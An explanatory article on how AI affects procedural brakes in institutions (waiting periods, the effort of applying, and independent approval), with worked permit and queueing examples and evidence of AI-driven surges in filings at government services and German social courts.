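# Time, effort and independent approval as brakes on institutions when AI does the work

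## What are the three kinds of friction?

In writing about institutions, friction is anything in a procedure that makes an action slower, more laborious or dependent on someone else. Examples are a notice period before a building permit takes effect, a long form that a small charity must fill in to apply for a grant, and a rule that a second official must sign any large payment. Friction is often only a nuisance, but it can also limit what people do. A grant office may receive only two hundred applications a year because its form is long, and a clerk who would like to pay a cousin's fake invoice may hold back because someone else has to sign.

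The subject has drawn new attention because AI systems now do much of the work that procedures used to require of people. How AI affects a brake on an institution depends on whether that brake consists of effort, time or independent approval. A language model can fill in a grant form and draft the supporting letters in minutes, but it cannot shorten a thirty-day notice period or supply the consent of an official who declines to sign.

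Friction is a neutral term. Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, calls friction "a pillar of democracy" but also treats language barriers as a friction worth removing, since they shut citizens out of debate and public services. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, regard friction only as a means to an end. They also distinguish it from transaction costs, the economist's term for the expense of making a deal, because much friction occurs where nobody is making a deal.

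*Clock-time friction* is a step that takes a fixed amount of calendar time, however much work goes into it. For example, a 1978 statute shields American presidential records from freedom-of-information requests for five years, and certain categories for twelve (Ohm and Frankle, *Desirable Inefficiency*, 2018). Hiring more archivists would not shorten either period.

*Effort-cost friction* is a step that holds people back because it takes work or skill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives job applications as an example in *Levels of Friction* (2025). Applying used to be so tedious that most people applied for too few jobs, and employers could advertise a post and consider all the applications they received.

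*Independent-party friction* is a step that requires the agreement of a separate person or body able to refuse. For example, when a bank's safe-deposit box has two locks and the customer holds one key and the bank the other, neither can open it alone.

### Telling them apart

We can sort most steps by asking three questions. What remains of the step if labour becomes free? What remains if everyone works ten times faster? What remains if one actor controls every desk the paperwork crosses?

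| Step | Labour becomes free | Everyone works ten times faster | One actor controls every desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records closed for five years | The full wait | The full wait | The full wait, unless that actor can also change the rule |
| A long application form | Almost nothing | About a tenth of the burden | The full burden |
| A second signature from another office | The power to refuse | The power to refuse, perhaps with a quicker answer | A formality |

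The question about speed is useful alongside the question about free labour because many waits that look like clock time have another cause. If a permit takes six months because a statute forbids the office to issue it sooner, faster staff do not shorten the wait. If it takes six months because the file is waiting behind other files, staff who work ten times faster reach it in about eighteen days, provided that applicants do not use their own new speed to file ten times as much. The office with the backlog is short of *review capacity*, the number of cases or hours of attention that reviewers can supply in a given period. (The *reviewer* is the side that examines an action, and the *proposer* is the side that wants it to go through.) A backlog is a shortage of labour, and it can vanish or double without any change in the rules.

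The question about control is needed because two roles can lose their separation even when the paperwork stays the same. *Governance Seams* (Frischmann and Ohm, 2023) describes how law schools grade exams anonymously. The registrar gives each student a number, proctors collect the scripts, the professor marks them by number, and the registrar then matches marks to names. If the professor also ran the registrar's office, the school could still use the numbers and envelopes, but the grading would no longer be anonymous. This is a borderline case of independent-party friction, since the registrar withholds information from the professor but does not judge the marks. Like the second signature, though, it is valuable only because two different people hold the two roles.

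A lock can impose all three kinds of friction at once. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey of computer security, discusses the "work factor", which compares the cost of getting round a mechanism with the attacker's resources. A password of four letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. Someone who types one guess every ten seconds would need about 53 days without sleep to try them all, and Saltzer and Schroeder say such a password might be adequate against an attacker at a terminal. A computer that tries a million a second would get through the same values in under half a second.

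With an enforced wait of one hour after each wrong guess, trying every value takes 52 years, however fast the computer is. If the box instead has no wait but needs a second key, which the bank keeps, the attacker with the fast computer still gets the password in half a second but has only one of the two things needed to open the box.

### What each kind does for an institution

Effort limits how many people try. It acts before any reviewer sees a case, so it takes little work from the institution, but it is also hard to notice because applications that nobody wrote leave no record. Mowshowitz lists several reasons why a friction may be load-bearing, meaning that something else depends on it, and most of them can apply to effort. Effort can ration a scarce resource where charging money would be impractical or would look bad, as with job applications. It can send a signal, as with a handwritten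 thank-you note, which is valued because it took time. It can also protect an offer that would be ruinous if everyone used it to the full. A shop can afford a generous returns policy partly because returning things is annoying, so most people who bother have an honest complaint.

A delay gives people time to find a problem, such as an error in the accounts or a clause on page ninety, and gives those with a right to object time to use it. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) argue that lawmakers do and should use rules about timing to reduce bad deliberation and agency problems, in which people who act on behalf of others pursue their own interests. Agency problems arise both within a legislature and between the legislature and the public. A rule that a bill must be open to view for a week before the vote can reduce both bad deliberation and agency problems, since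 it gives members outside the leadership time to read the bill and voters time to hear of it. But a delay doesn't block an action by itself. If nobody looks during a thirty-day wait, or if those who look have no standing to object, the action goes ahead unchanged.

A separate approver can say no, a safeguard that Saltzer and Schroeder call *separation of privilege*. They credit Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. A mechanism that needs two keys is sturdier than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it. Their examples are a safe-deposit box and a defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only when two people both give the correct command.

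A second keyholder does not protect equally well against accidents, breaches of trust and deception. The two holders rarely have the same accident at the same time, and a breach of trust requires them to conspire. But a second holder helps against deception only if the story that fooled the first does not also fool the second, and handing out two keys does nothing to ensure that.

### Minimum delays and deadlines

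A rule about time can set a *minimum delay*, which forbids an action until a set time has passed, or a *deadline*, which requires an action by a set time. The five-year closure of presidential records is a minimum delay. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) call it extremely common for Congress to require an agency to start or finish something by a specific date.

How much pressure a deadline puts on an agency depends on what happens if the agency misses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes Congress's options when it wants a regulation written. If Congress sets no deadline, a general statute still requires the agency to act within a reasonable time. Congress can go further by setting a nonbinding target date, a binding statutory deadline, or a deadline with a penalty. People affected by a delay can sue to compel certain actions, and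 Congress's choice affects what a court can do for them.

AI cannot shorten a minimum delay, but it can change how much each side gets done before the delay ends. A deadline is more vulnerable to AI because it limits the reviewer's time but not the proposer's output.

The same time limit is often a minimum delay for one party and a deadline for another. Suppose a planning office has thirty days to object to a building plan, and the builder may start on day thirty-one if the office hasn't responded. The office can examine a hundred plans in that time, but builders with AI drafting tools begin to send three hundred. Every builder still waits the full thirty days, but two hundred of them then legally start work on plans that nobody has read. If the law instead treated silence as a refusal, the same surge would block two hundred projects, including sound ones.

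### Real procedures mix the kinds

A lawsuit involves all three kinds of friction. Someone has to draft the claim, which takes legal skill or the money to hire it. The defendant then has time to respond, ordinarily 21 days after service in American federal courts. This creates a minimum delay for the claimant, who cannot ask to win by default until that time has run out. Finally, a judge, who works for neither side, may dismiss the claim.

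The three questions have different answers for this procedure. If labour becomes free, the drafting barrier disappears, but the 21-day wait and the judge's power to dismiss remain. If the claimant also controlled the judge's decision, the judgment would be worthless, however long the wait and however laborious the pleadings. The judge is both an independent party who can refuse and a person with limited working hours. The power to refuse does not depend on how much work drafting takes, but the judge's hours come under strain as soon as more claims arrive. Mowshowitz expects this strain if AI makes filing easy, because many more suits become worth bringing and threats to sue become credible, and the courts may be overwhelmed. AI also helps defendants, but Mowshowitz thinks this only partly offsets the change.

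Smaller devices mix the kinds too. Frischmann and Ohm reproduce an analysis that lists both delay and labour among the direct effects of a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website sets to tell people from automated programs. For online contracts, which most people accept with an unthinking click, Frischmann and Benesch suggest "speed bumps" that would make the customer scroll through the terms or answer a question about the important ones. Such a bump takes a few seconds and some thought. Software that read the terms and answered the question for the customer would remove the thought and leave at most the delay, so the bump would fail a designer who wanted the customer to deliberate.

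### Where the distinction comes from

Ohm and Frankle, a law professor and a computer scientist, give the fullest account of deliberate slowness. They examine systems whose designers added waste on purpose, although computer scientists are taught early to remove it. They define efficiency as the extent to which a system minimises its use of time, energy, space or cost while working correctly. A *desirably inefficient* system falls short of that standard on a "basic problem" in order to solve a related "enhanced problem". Their plainest example is a phone's passcode screen. The basic problem is to let a user reach the data, and the enhanced problem is to keep thieves out while letting forgetful owners in. The phone handles the enhanced problem by making people wait after wrong guesses.

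Ohm and Frankle anticipate an economist's objection that the designer has found an efficient solution to a different problem. They respond by requiring that a machine be able to measure success at the basic problem, while defining success at the enhanced problem takes human judgment, values or discretion. This excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as a large car that burns more fuel to carry more luggage. Whether or not this satisfies the economist, the dispute matters little for institutions, because it is about the word "inefficient" and doesn't affect how the mechanism works.

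They find four design patterns that recur, though not every system has all of them.

- Filtering: the burden falls unevenly on wanted and unwanted users. The iPhone of their day imposed no wait for the first four wrong passcodes, then one minute after the fifth, five after the sixth, fifteen after the seventh and eighth, and an hour after the ninth. An owner with clumsy thumbs hardly notices; a thief working through the possibilities gets nowhere. The sorting is imperfect, and they admit that some owners will mistype seven times and some thieves will get lucky on the fifth try.
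- Countermeasures against evasion: somebody always wants to skip the wait, so the designer has to make sure that it happens. On the iPhone a dedicated chip enforces it, and restarting the phone restarts the timer. One stock exchange delays orders by sending them through a long coil of cable.
- Tunability: a designer can turn the burden up or down, and can make it climb in steps, as the passcode delays do. Too little fails to protect anything, and too much makes the system unusable.
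- Decentralisation: some of these systems manage without a central authority. Proof of work, a puzzle that costs a computer energy to solve, lets the receiver of a message check that the sender has paid that cost without asking anyone else.

The last pattern shows a gap in Ohm and Frankle's account, which leaves out another person's consent. They sort their examples by the resource each one uses up: time, energy and computation, or mental exertion. These categories cover clock time and effort, but in the decentralised systems the inefficiency is what allows the designer to do without a trusted third party. Ohm and Frankle also limit their definition to digital systems and treat speed bumps, stop signs and other physical or institutional cases as analogies.

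Ohm's later work with Frischmann applies the idea of designed friction to committees, homes and exam offices as well as to software. They define a "governance seam" as a boundary where friction allows somebody to govern. They contrast it with the speed bump, which governs drivers directly and lets nobody decide anything. This distinction is close to the one between friction from an independent party and the other two kinds, but it differs because they count the CAPTCHA, which works mainly by demanding effort, as supporting a seam.

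The older source is better on approval by a separate party with the power to refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to stored information, but they took the principle of two keys held by different people from vaults and weapons, and it applies unchanged to a payments office. They were more doubtful about the work factor, which they list among ideas that apply only imperfectly to computers, because an attacker often wins by waiting for a fault or looking for a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes.

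Mowshowitz measures the amount of friction on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 0 is for things that happen automatically or by default, level 1 for things that are legal and easy, and level 2 for things that are available but annoying. Levels 3 and 4 cover illegal acts, first with some risk of trouble and then with active efforts to stop the offender. Level 5 is for acts such as terrorism, which governments will go to almost any length to prevent, and level 6 is for the physically impossible. Mowshowitz thinks less friction is better by default, but that a drop of one level can change the nature of an activity. For example, participation in sports betting in the United States rose sharply when it went from level 2 to level 1. On this account, current AI moves many tasks from level 2 to level 1, and some of them nearly to 0.

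The scale measures how much friction there is, not what kind. A permit that takes two weeks of form-filling and one that takes two weeks of compulsory waiting would both be at level 2. If every applicant had a capable AI system, the form-filling permit would drop to level 1, while the waiting permit would stay at level 2.

The division into clock time, effort and independent approval is a composite that appears in none of these sources. The first two kinds come largely from Ohm and Frankle's list of resources, and the third from Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys. The expectation that AI will shift some frictions and not others starts from Mowshowitz's levels. Frischmann and Benesch compare frictions on six points, including purpose, scope and who governs the device, and a regulator designing a new measure might well prefer their list. The three-way division is useful for the narrower task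 of predicting what happens to a procedure when the labour in it becomes cheap.

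## Why would AI wear down effort before time and approval?

The argument assumes that AI does work that people used to do, that a fixed waiting period lasts the same time however much work is done, and that an approver's power to refuse comes from a statute, a contract or an office rather than from the effort of applying. If so, AI reduces the effort that a procedure demands of people but does not change the waiting period or the veto.

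Effort also disappears without anyone deciding to remove it. When applicants start using AI for their own convenience, a form that used to take a weekend takes ten minutes, even though the institution has not changed it. By contrast, someone must change a rule to end a waiting period, and a veto lasts until someone takes it away from the approver or the approver stops using it.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, describe how the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many came from AI. They write that the old system "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume", and that recipients cannot keep up once AI removes the difficulty. They see the same pattern in letters to newspapers, comments to lawmakers, court filings and job applications. A magazine had little reason to write down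 a limit on submissions while a story took weeks to write.

The premise about labour holds better for some kinds of work than others. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, distinguishes work done in physical space, such as clinical trials and fieldwork, from work done almost entirely with information, such as patent specifications, academic manuscripts and legal briefs. A submission based on fieldwork includes elements AI cannot generate, so the paper predicts that such submissions will change more slowly. A building application that needs soil samples therefore still takes some of the effort it used to, while one that needs only a ten-page statement of community benefit takes very little of it.

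### A permit in numbers

In an invented example, a building permit takes 300 days. The paperwork takes 200 days of labour, then the law imposes a 60-day wait, and then an outside body, such as a water authority, takes 40 days to give its approval. Now suppose AI makes the labour ten times faster and changes nothing else.

| | Before AI | Labour ten times faster | Labour takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
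| Labour | 200 days | 20 days | 0 days |
| Mandatory wait | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Outside approval | 40 days | 40 days | 40 days |
| Total | 300 days | 120 days | 100 days |
| Wait and approval as a share of the total | 33% | 83% | 100% |

If the labour goes ten times faster, the permit is issued only two and a half times faster. Even if the labour took no time, the permit would still take 100 days, so it can never be issued more than three times faster.

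This is *Amdahl's law*, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share *p* of the original time can be speeded up, and that part becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

For the permit, *p* is two thirds and *s* is 10, which gives a speed-up of 2.5. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*), or 3. Labour a hundred times faster would cut the permit to 102 days, only 18 fewer than with labour ten times faster.

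Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, takes the law to mean that a system's slowest component limits its speed. This is slightly imprecise, because the limit comes from whatever does not speed up, however small a part of the total it was before. Labour was the permit's slowest component at the start, but it set no lasting limit.

The change also gives people new reasons to oppose the waiting period. Cutting it from 60 days to 30 would have saved a builder 10% of the total time before AI, but saves 25% with it. A builder who never thought about the waiting period when the paperwork took most of a year may now find it worth lobbying against.

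The example assumes that the water authority's work and the mandatory wait don't overlap. If they did, the permit would take 260 days at first and 60 with instant labour, so the process could become more than four times as fast. The example also treats the authority's 40 days as fixed, but most of that time may be due to a backlog, which AI can lengthen.

### What happens when more people apply

When applications take less effort, people are likely to submit more of them. Lichtenberg cites the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a range of applicants who use AI, from those who draft what they would have submitted anyway, only faster, to those who try to submit as much as possible and make it likely to pass. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026)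 finds possible surges of this kind in 11 jurisdictions and calls the result "congested bureaucracy", a term that Piedrahita and colleagues proposed.

A simple formula from queueing theory shows why a modest surge can do so much harm:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

The mean time is measured from a file's arrival to the decision on it. Capacity and arrivals are in files per week. The formula describes a single desk where files arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. It holds only while arrivals stay below capacity.

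An office that can handle 100 files a week and receives 90 finishes each one in half a working day on average, including waiting time. If arrivals rise by a tenth, to 99, the average becomes a full working week, ten times as long, and the average number of files in the office rises from about 9 to about 99. The delay grows this much because files arrive in bunches, and an office with little spare capacity rarely clears one bunch before the next arrives.

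At 110 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by ten files a week and reaches 520 after a year, more than five weeks' work. But if the office raises its capacity to 120 files a week, the average time falls back to 0.1 week, because capacity again exceeds arrivals by ten.

*Flow-by-Flow* points out that the burden on reviewers is the number of submissions multiplied by their length, so capping the number does not protect reviewers if each submission gets longer. An office that can read 100 ten-page files a week can read only 50 twenty-page ones.

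A surge in applications could cancel the time the builder saved by using AI. If the extra applications made the water authority take 220 days instead of 40, the permit would again take 300 days, even though the labour had fallen from 200 days to 20.

### Reviewers also get AI

One objection is that officials can use the same tools as applicants. The queue formula partly supports this. If AI adds more to the office's capacity than to arrivals, files move faster.

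Some offices have become faster after adopting AI. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) follows a Brazilian government unit that began working with AI under a structured method in 2024. Its average processing time fell by 18.2%, from 17.92 days to 14.66. The time for one type of case, the enforcement of decisions, fell by 95.5%, from 17.82 days to 0.81. One would expect such a gap if AI speeds up only some of the work. The study compares two years in one unit, which introduced the method and the AI together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the software.

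Institutions also tend to adopt tools later than individuals do. In Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says individual developers and start-ups take up a new AI product many months before large companies, which have to put it through legal and security checks, justify the expense and roll it out to thousands of staff.

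According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), American federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by spring 2026, under rules that require inventories and risk management for the highest-stakes uses. The count shows that agencies use AI widely, but it does not measure how many more cases they can review. The paper concludes that, despite this use, regulated companies have tools that regulators cannot match.

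AI may also help with only part of a review. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model a journal that checks whether papers are technically sound and judges whether they are important. AI increasingly does the technical check at scale, but judging importance requires scarce attention from experts who are accountable for the decision. Valid but unimportant papers pass the technical check, so editors still have to judge them even if the check improves.

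Even the technical check can be unreliable. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. At a journal the agents founded, referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected versions. A fast reviewer who objects to good and bad papers at nearly the same rate adds little useful capacity.

When both sides have similar tools, the total amount of work can also increase. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that when both sides of a lawsuit become more productive, each has to do more to get the same result. They cite the precedent of discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange documents before trial. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but lawyers used the growing number of digital files to impose costs on their opponents. Large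 American companies reported that their average litigation costs in bigger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though Curl and colleagues warn that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation caused the rise.

AI reduces the effort needed to meet a fixed requirement, such as completing a form. In a contest, where success depends on doing better than someone else, each task takes less effort, but winning may take as much as before.

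If the requirement stays fixed, reviewers' use of AI affects how long the congestion lasts, but effort is still the first brake to weaken. An office that doubles its capacity may make quick decisions again, but the applicants whom the long form once discouraged will still apply.

### A legislature can abolish a delay overnight

The permit's 60-day wait lasts only as long as the law requires it, and a city council could repeal that law in one vote. The city would then lose the delay before it lost the effort of applying, which might wear away over several years as builders adopt AI.

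AI strengthens the case for repeal, because the wait's share of the permit's total time grows from a fifth to half. It can also help legislators find rules to cut. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes researchers who scanned 500 million words of state law to trace the growth of reporting requirements and now offer governments a tool for clearing them up. Reporting requirements mostly impose effort rather than delay, but a similar search could find waiting periods.

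Governments differ greatly in how fast they remove a delay that has become harmful. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, far faster than usual. By contrast, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from not modernising it has become plain.

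So the argument can claim that effort falls "first" only in the sense that it falls by default. A legal delay stays in place unless somebody proposes a repeal, and the people it protects have a chance to oppose that. Where a government is already eager to cut delays, this difference does little to predict which brake will weaken sooner.

### Approvers may hand over their judgement just as early

Deciding well whether to refuse takes work, because someone has to read the file. Curl and colleagues expect judges who face a flood of legal work to take longer over disputes or to delegate more to assistants, which would lower the quality of their decisions. Schneier and Sanders report that academic reviewers increasingly use AI to evaluate papers, that courts use it to sort and process cases, and that employers use it to screen applicants.

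People whose approval is required can keep the right to say no while doing less of the checking themselves. An official at a water authority might begin by asking an AI system for summaries, then ask for recommendations, and after a hundred sensible recommendations stop opening the files. The authority would still have to approve every permit, and the official would still sign. If the applicant's AI and the official's AI also make the same mistakes, the official's AI may catch very little.

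This objection is the most damaging to the argument, because an approver's scrutiny can fade as effort does, through many small conveniences and without a public decision. If a surge in applications pushes an official to delegate to an AI tool, effort has still fallen first and caused the loss of scrutiny. But an official may delegate even without a surge, because the tool saves time. Effort and scrutiny then decline together, and the claim that effort goes first holds only in comparison with the official's legal power, which outlasts both.

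The legal power still has some value, because the official can start reading files again, or a superior or a court can insist on it. The effort of writing is much harder to bring back, since applicants have no reason to give up their tools. The official also remains answerable for the decision. In Bichler and Gopal's model, a journal's endorsement has value for a similar reason: accountable people decide by criteria that a scholarly community governs. The model does not assume that human reviewers judge importance better than AI does. An editor who signs recommendations without reading them is still formally accountable, but this restrains the editor only if somebody later asks for reasons.

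### How long will the other brakes hold?

If the argument is right, procedures will come to consist mostly of waits and approvals, and observers disagree about how long those will hold. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades. They argue that a new capability has to become a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt, and that the speed of each stage is limited. In their guide to the essay, they add that a more capable model will not overcome the barriers to adoption, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system.

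They also think many of those limits *should* lie outside it, and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Their forecast therefore depends partly on people choosing to keep the limits in place. Curl and colleagues apply the same view to law, arguing that AI can speed up a case only as much as judges, lawyers and clients can keep up, unless people give up human involvement.

The forecast of slow change does not extend to everyone who uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They were writing about misuse such as cyberattacks, but the point also applies to a person who can send a thousand applications to a public office today, when the office may need a year to change its procedures.

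In a 2024 essay, Amodei instead expects the remaining limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but expects it to get round many of them over time. These limits are the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, the laws of physics and constraints from humans, such as legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. Researchers might replace some animal experiments with work on cells, improve the trial system, or help to create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy around trials. On this basis, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

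*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress because it treats institutional and legal constraints as more binding. Amodei's later remarks give those constraints a good deal of weight. In the interview with Patel, he describes "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast" and says that the pipeline for approving drugs will "get jammed up" as AI speeds up their discovery. Lichtenberg reports that at a press briefing in May 2026, Amodei invoked Amdahl's law but added that things in an economy are flexible and tend to move.

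For the invented permit, both camps can accept that the 200 days of labour will shrink, but they disagree about the other 100. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to shorten them slowly, if at all, while Amodei expects people to use AI on the rules themselves or move their business somewhere with lighter rules. Moving lets them avoid an approver without repealing a rule or persuading anyone. A drug company can run its trial in another country, but a builder who needs water on a particular plot has to deal with the authority that supplies it.

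Amodei also wants the drug-approval process to change. He thinks regulators built it for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects, and that many AI-discovered drugs will be so clearly safe and effective that they need less review. Regulators can confirm this forecast for a particular drug only by examining the evidence from its trials.

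## What has happened where effort limited demand?

If effort was holding demand down, demand should have risen most in services that accept free text, charge little or nothing, and set no limit on how much a person can send. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) lists several channels where effort has limited demand: planning objections, letters to elected representatives, freedom-of-information requests and consultation responses. Officials in many countries now report more submissions, longer ones, or both, and they often blame AI. The increase is easier to establish than how much AI contributed to it.

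### A search in twelve countries

*Flooding* is a surge in the number or length of submissions that strains the body receiving them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, the widest survey so far, distinguishes quantitative flooding, in which more requests arrive, from qualitative flooding, in which each request becomes longer or more complex. The survey covers people who use ordinary chatbots as well as AI agents.

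The researchers looked at 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to public consultations, in 12 countries: the United States, Brazil, Britain, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Denmark, Estonia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that AI use might be straining, about 190 per country. Other model calls then gathered evidence on each candidate and criticised it, for up to five rounds, and a human reviewer made the final decision.

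A service had to meet three criteria to enter the dataset:

- AI could plausibly make that particular service easier to use, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- Officials or another good source showed that demand had changed in a matching way. A rising line in the statistics did not suffice.
- A government source or a reputable outsider had publicly attributed the change to AI.

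Fewer than one candidate in twenty met all three criteria. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, including 19 in justice and legal services, 10 in regulatory complaints and 9 in benefits. The number of requests rose in 50 cases (60%), and requests grew longer or more complex in 76 (90%). Both changes occurred in 42 cases, while 34 showed only longer or more complex requests and 8 showed only a rise in number.

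In 87% of cases, people had a chatbot write something that sounded legally competent and then handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no clear signs of software completing processes on government websites by itself, but officials might not notice if it did, because a tick-box form, unlike a long letter, contains no prose that a clerk could recognise as a chatbot's. Most of the people involved acted in good faith. The exceptions include Brazilians who sought disability benefits with fake medical certificates and organised groups in the United States that submitted mass challenges to voter registrations.

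Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. These figures don't show that most officials with rising workloads blame AI, because the third criterion included only services where somebody had done so. The dataset therefore excludes services where demand rose but the agency blamed a recession, as well as services whose users took up AI without sending more. A causal estimate would need those cases for comparison. It would also need figures over time, which only 25 of the 84 cases have. For these reasons, the researchers make no claim about how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused.

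They argue that a rival explanation would have to account for many separate bodies making the same mistake. This argument is stronger for the length of letters than for their number. A judge who reads a letter citing a ruling that doesn't exist has some evidence of how the claimant wrote it, but a registrar can't tell from a rising count why people sent more letters. The mistakes also might not be independent, since officials in different countries read similar news and an overstretched office may prefer to blame a cause outside its control.

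The survey also charts yearly volumes for 12 services from 2018 to 2025, and some were already rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Demand for public services depends on the law, the economy and the ease of applying, and governments were making it easier to apply long before chatbots. In Boston, for example, an app for requesting city services increased reports by 33%. If a service moved its form online in 2021 and began to receive letters written with chatbots in 2023, both changes could have contributed to a continuous rise in its volume.

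### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. They are a good place to look for an effect because people can file without a lawyer and generally pay no court fee, although Saxony and Hesse have proposed one, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026). The flooding survey cites a legal news site's report that some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI. The courts' statistics show that total cases rose by less, and that only urgent applications rose by about 55%.

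Two of the most detailed official accounts are Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), which covers the seven social courts in Hesse, and Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), from a court that serves about 2.3 million people in western Germany.

| New cases | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse, all cases | 17,067 | 20,330 | +19% |
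| Duisburg, all cases | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13% |
| Duisburg, ordinary claims | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10% |
| Duisburg, urgent applications | 705 | 1,080 | +53% |

Elsewhere the totals rose by similar or smaller amounts. Saxony's three social courts received 15,063 new cases in 2025, up 8.2%, according to Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*. The total at the appeal court for Berlin and Brandenburg rose 11%, from 3,289 to 3,648, according to Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg's *Bilanz 2025* (2026).

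An urgent application asks for a provisional decision when the applicant cannot wait for a full judgment. In Duisburg, urgent applications took 1.65 months on average in 2025, compared with 13.65 months for ordinary claims. The applicant has to show urgency, but the judge only has to find the claim more likely than not to be justified, rather than be almost certain of it. One letter can therefore bring money within weeks, so easier drafting might be expected to matter most in this kind of procedure.

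The surge grew in 2026. Hesse's courts received 6,138 new cases in the first quarter, 46% more than a year earlier. Urgent applications rose to about 1,400, or 23% of new cases, from a quarterly average of roughly 760, or 15%, in 2025. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) cites national figures from two advice organisations and a lawyers' association, which show that urgent cases against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support, rose by 125% between January and July compared with the same months of 2025, while ordinary lawsuits rose by about 19%. In an interview for *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026), the president of the Federal Social Court blames AI for the increase in urgent cases and warns that it could block the justice system.

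The evidence for AI's role comes mostly from judges' reading of the filings. The Duisburg court says the jump began in the second half of 2025 and that many of the applications came from people without lawyers. Their filings were often extremely long, and some cited laws or judgments that do not exist. The court thinks people turn to chatbots to overcome language barriers or because they cannot find a specialist lawyer. But Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) notes that people rarely label their filings as AI-written, so estimates rest on judges' experience. In a reply published by the Bundestag, the federal government said it knew that people used AI for court filings but had no concrete findings of a current increase.

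### Hardship, policy or AI?

Wilhelm Wolf, who heads Hesse's higher social court, attributes the rise in cases to a strained economy and higher living costs. Wolf expects welfare reforms to push the numbers higher and blames AI mainly for making filings longer. In a document from the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's government also explains a slight rise in cases there without citing AI, pointing instead to the economy, changes in the law, the end of special pandemic rules and stricter decisions on health and care benefits.

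The organisations that Sell quotes say jobcentres have become much harsher. Germany's new system of basic income support took effect only on 1 July 2026, so its rules cannot explain the increase in the months before. But jobcentres may have changed how they applied the old rules.

In disputes over basic income support, ordinary claims in Duisburg rose by 1% in 2025, from 2,530 to 2,555, while urgent applications rose by 45%, from 503 to 728. If jobcentres had simply made more bad decisions, ordinary claims should have risen more. Chatbots might explain the gap, since applicants without lawyers can now use them to write urgent applications. But jobcentres may also have made more decisions that people urgently need reversed, such as stopping rent money, because someone who loses it cannot wait a year for a judgment.

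Urgent applications in social assistance doubled at the Duisburg court, and the court's report describes a cause unrelated to AI. A regional authority changed its practice on paying for assistants who support children in day nurseries, and most of the disputes that followed were urgent cases. The report doesn't say how many there were, so the doubling doesn't measure AI's effect.

The types of case that increased don't settle the dispute either. In Hesse, new cases rose by 42% for basic income support, 32% for social assistance and asylum seekers' benefits, and only 9% for pensions, while accident insurance cases didn't rise at all. Hardship would produce this pattern because it drives people towards means-tested benefits, but AI could produce it too. Judges in Gelsenkirchen believe that people without lawyers used AI to write a considerable share of the filings on basic income support, at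 least partly. The judges see less of this in other fields.

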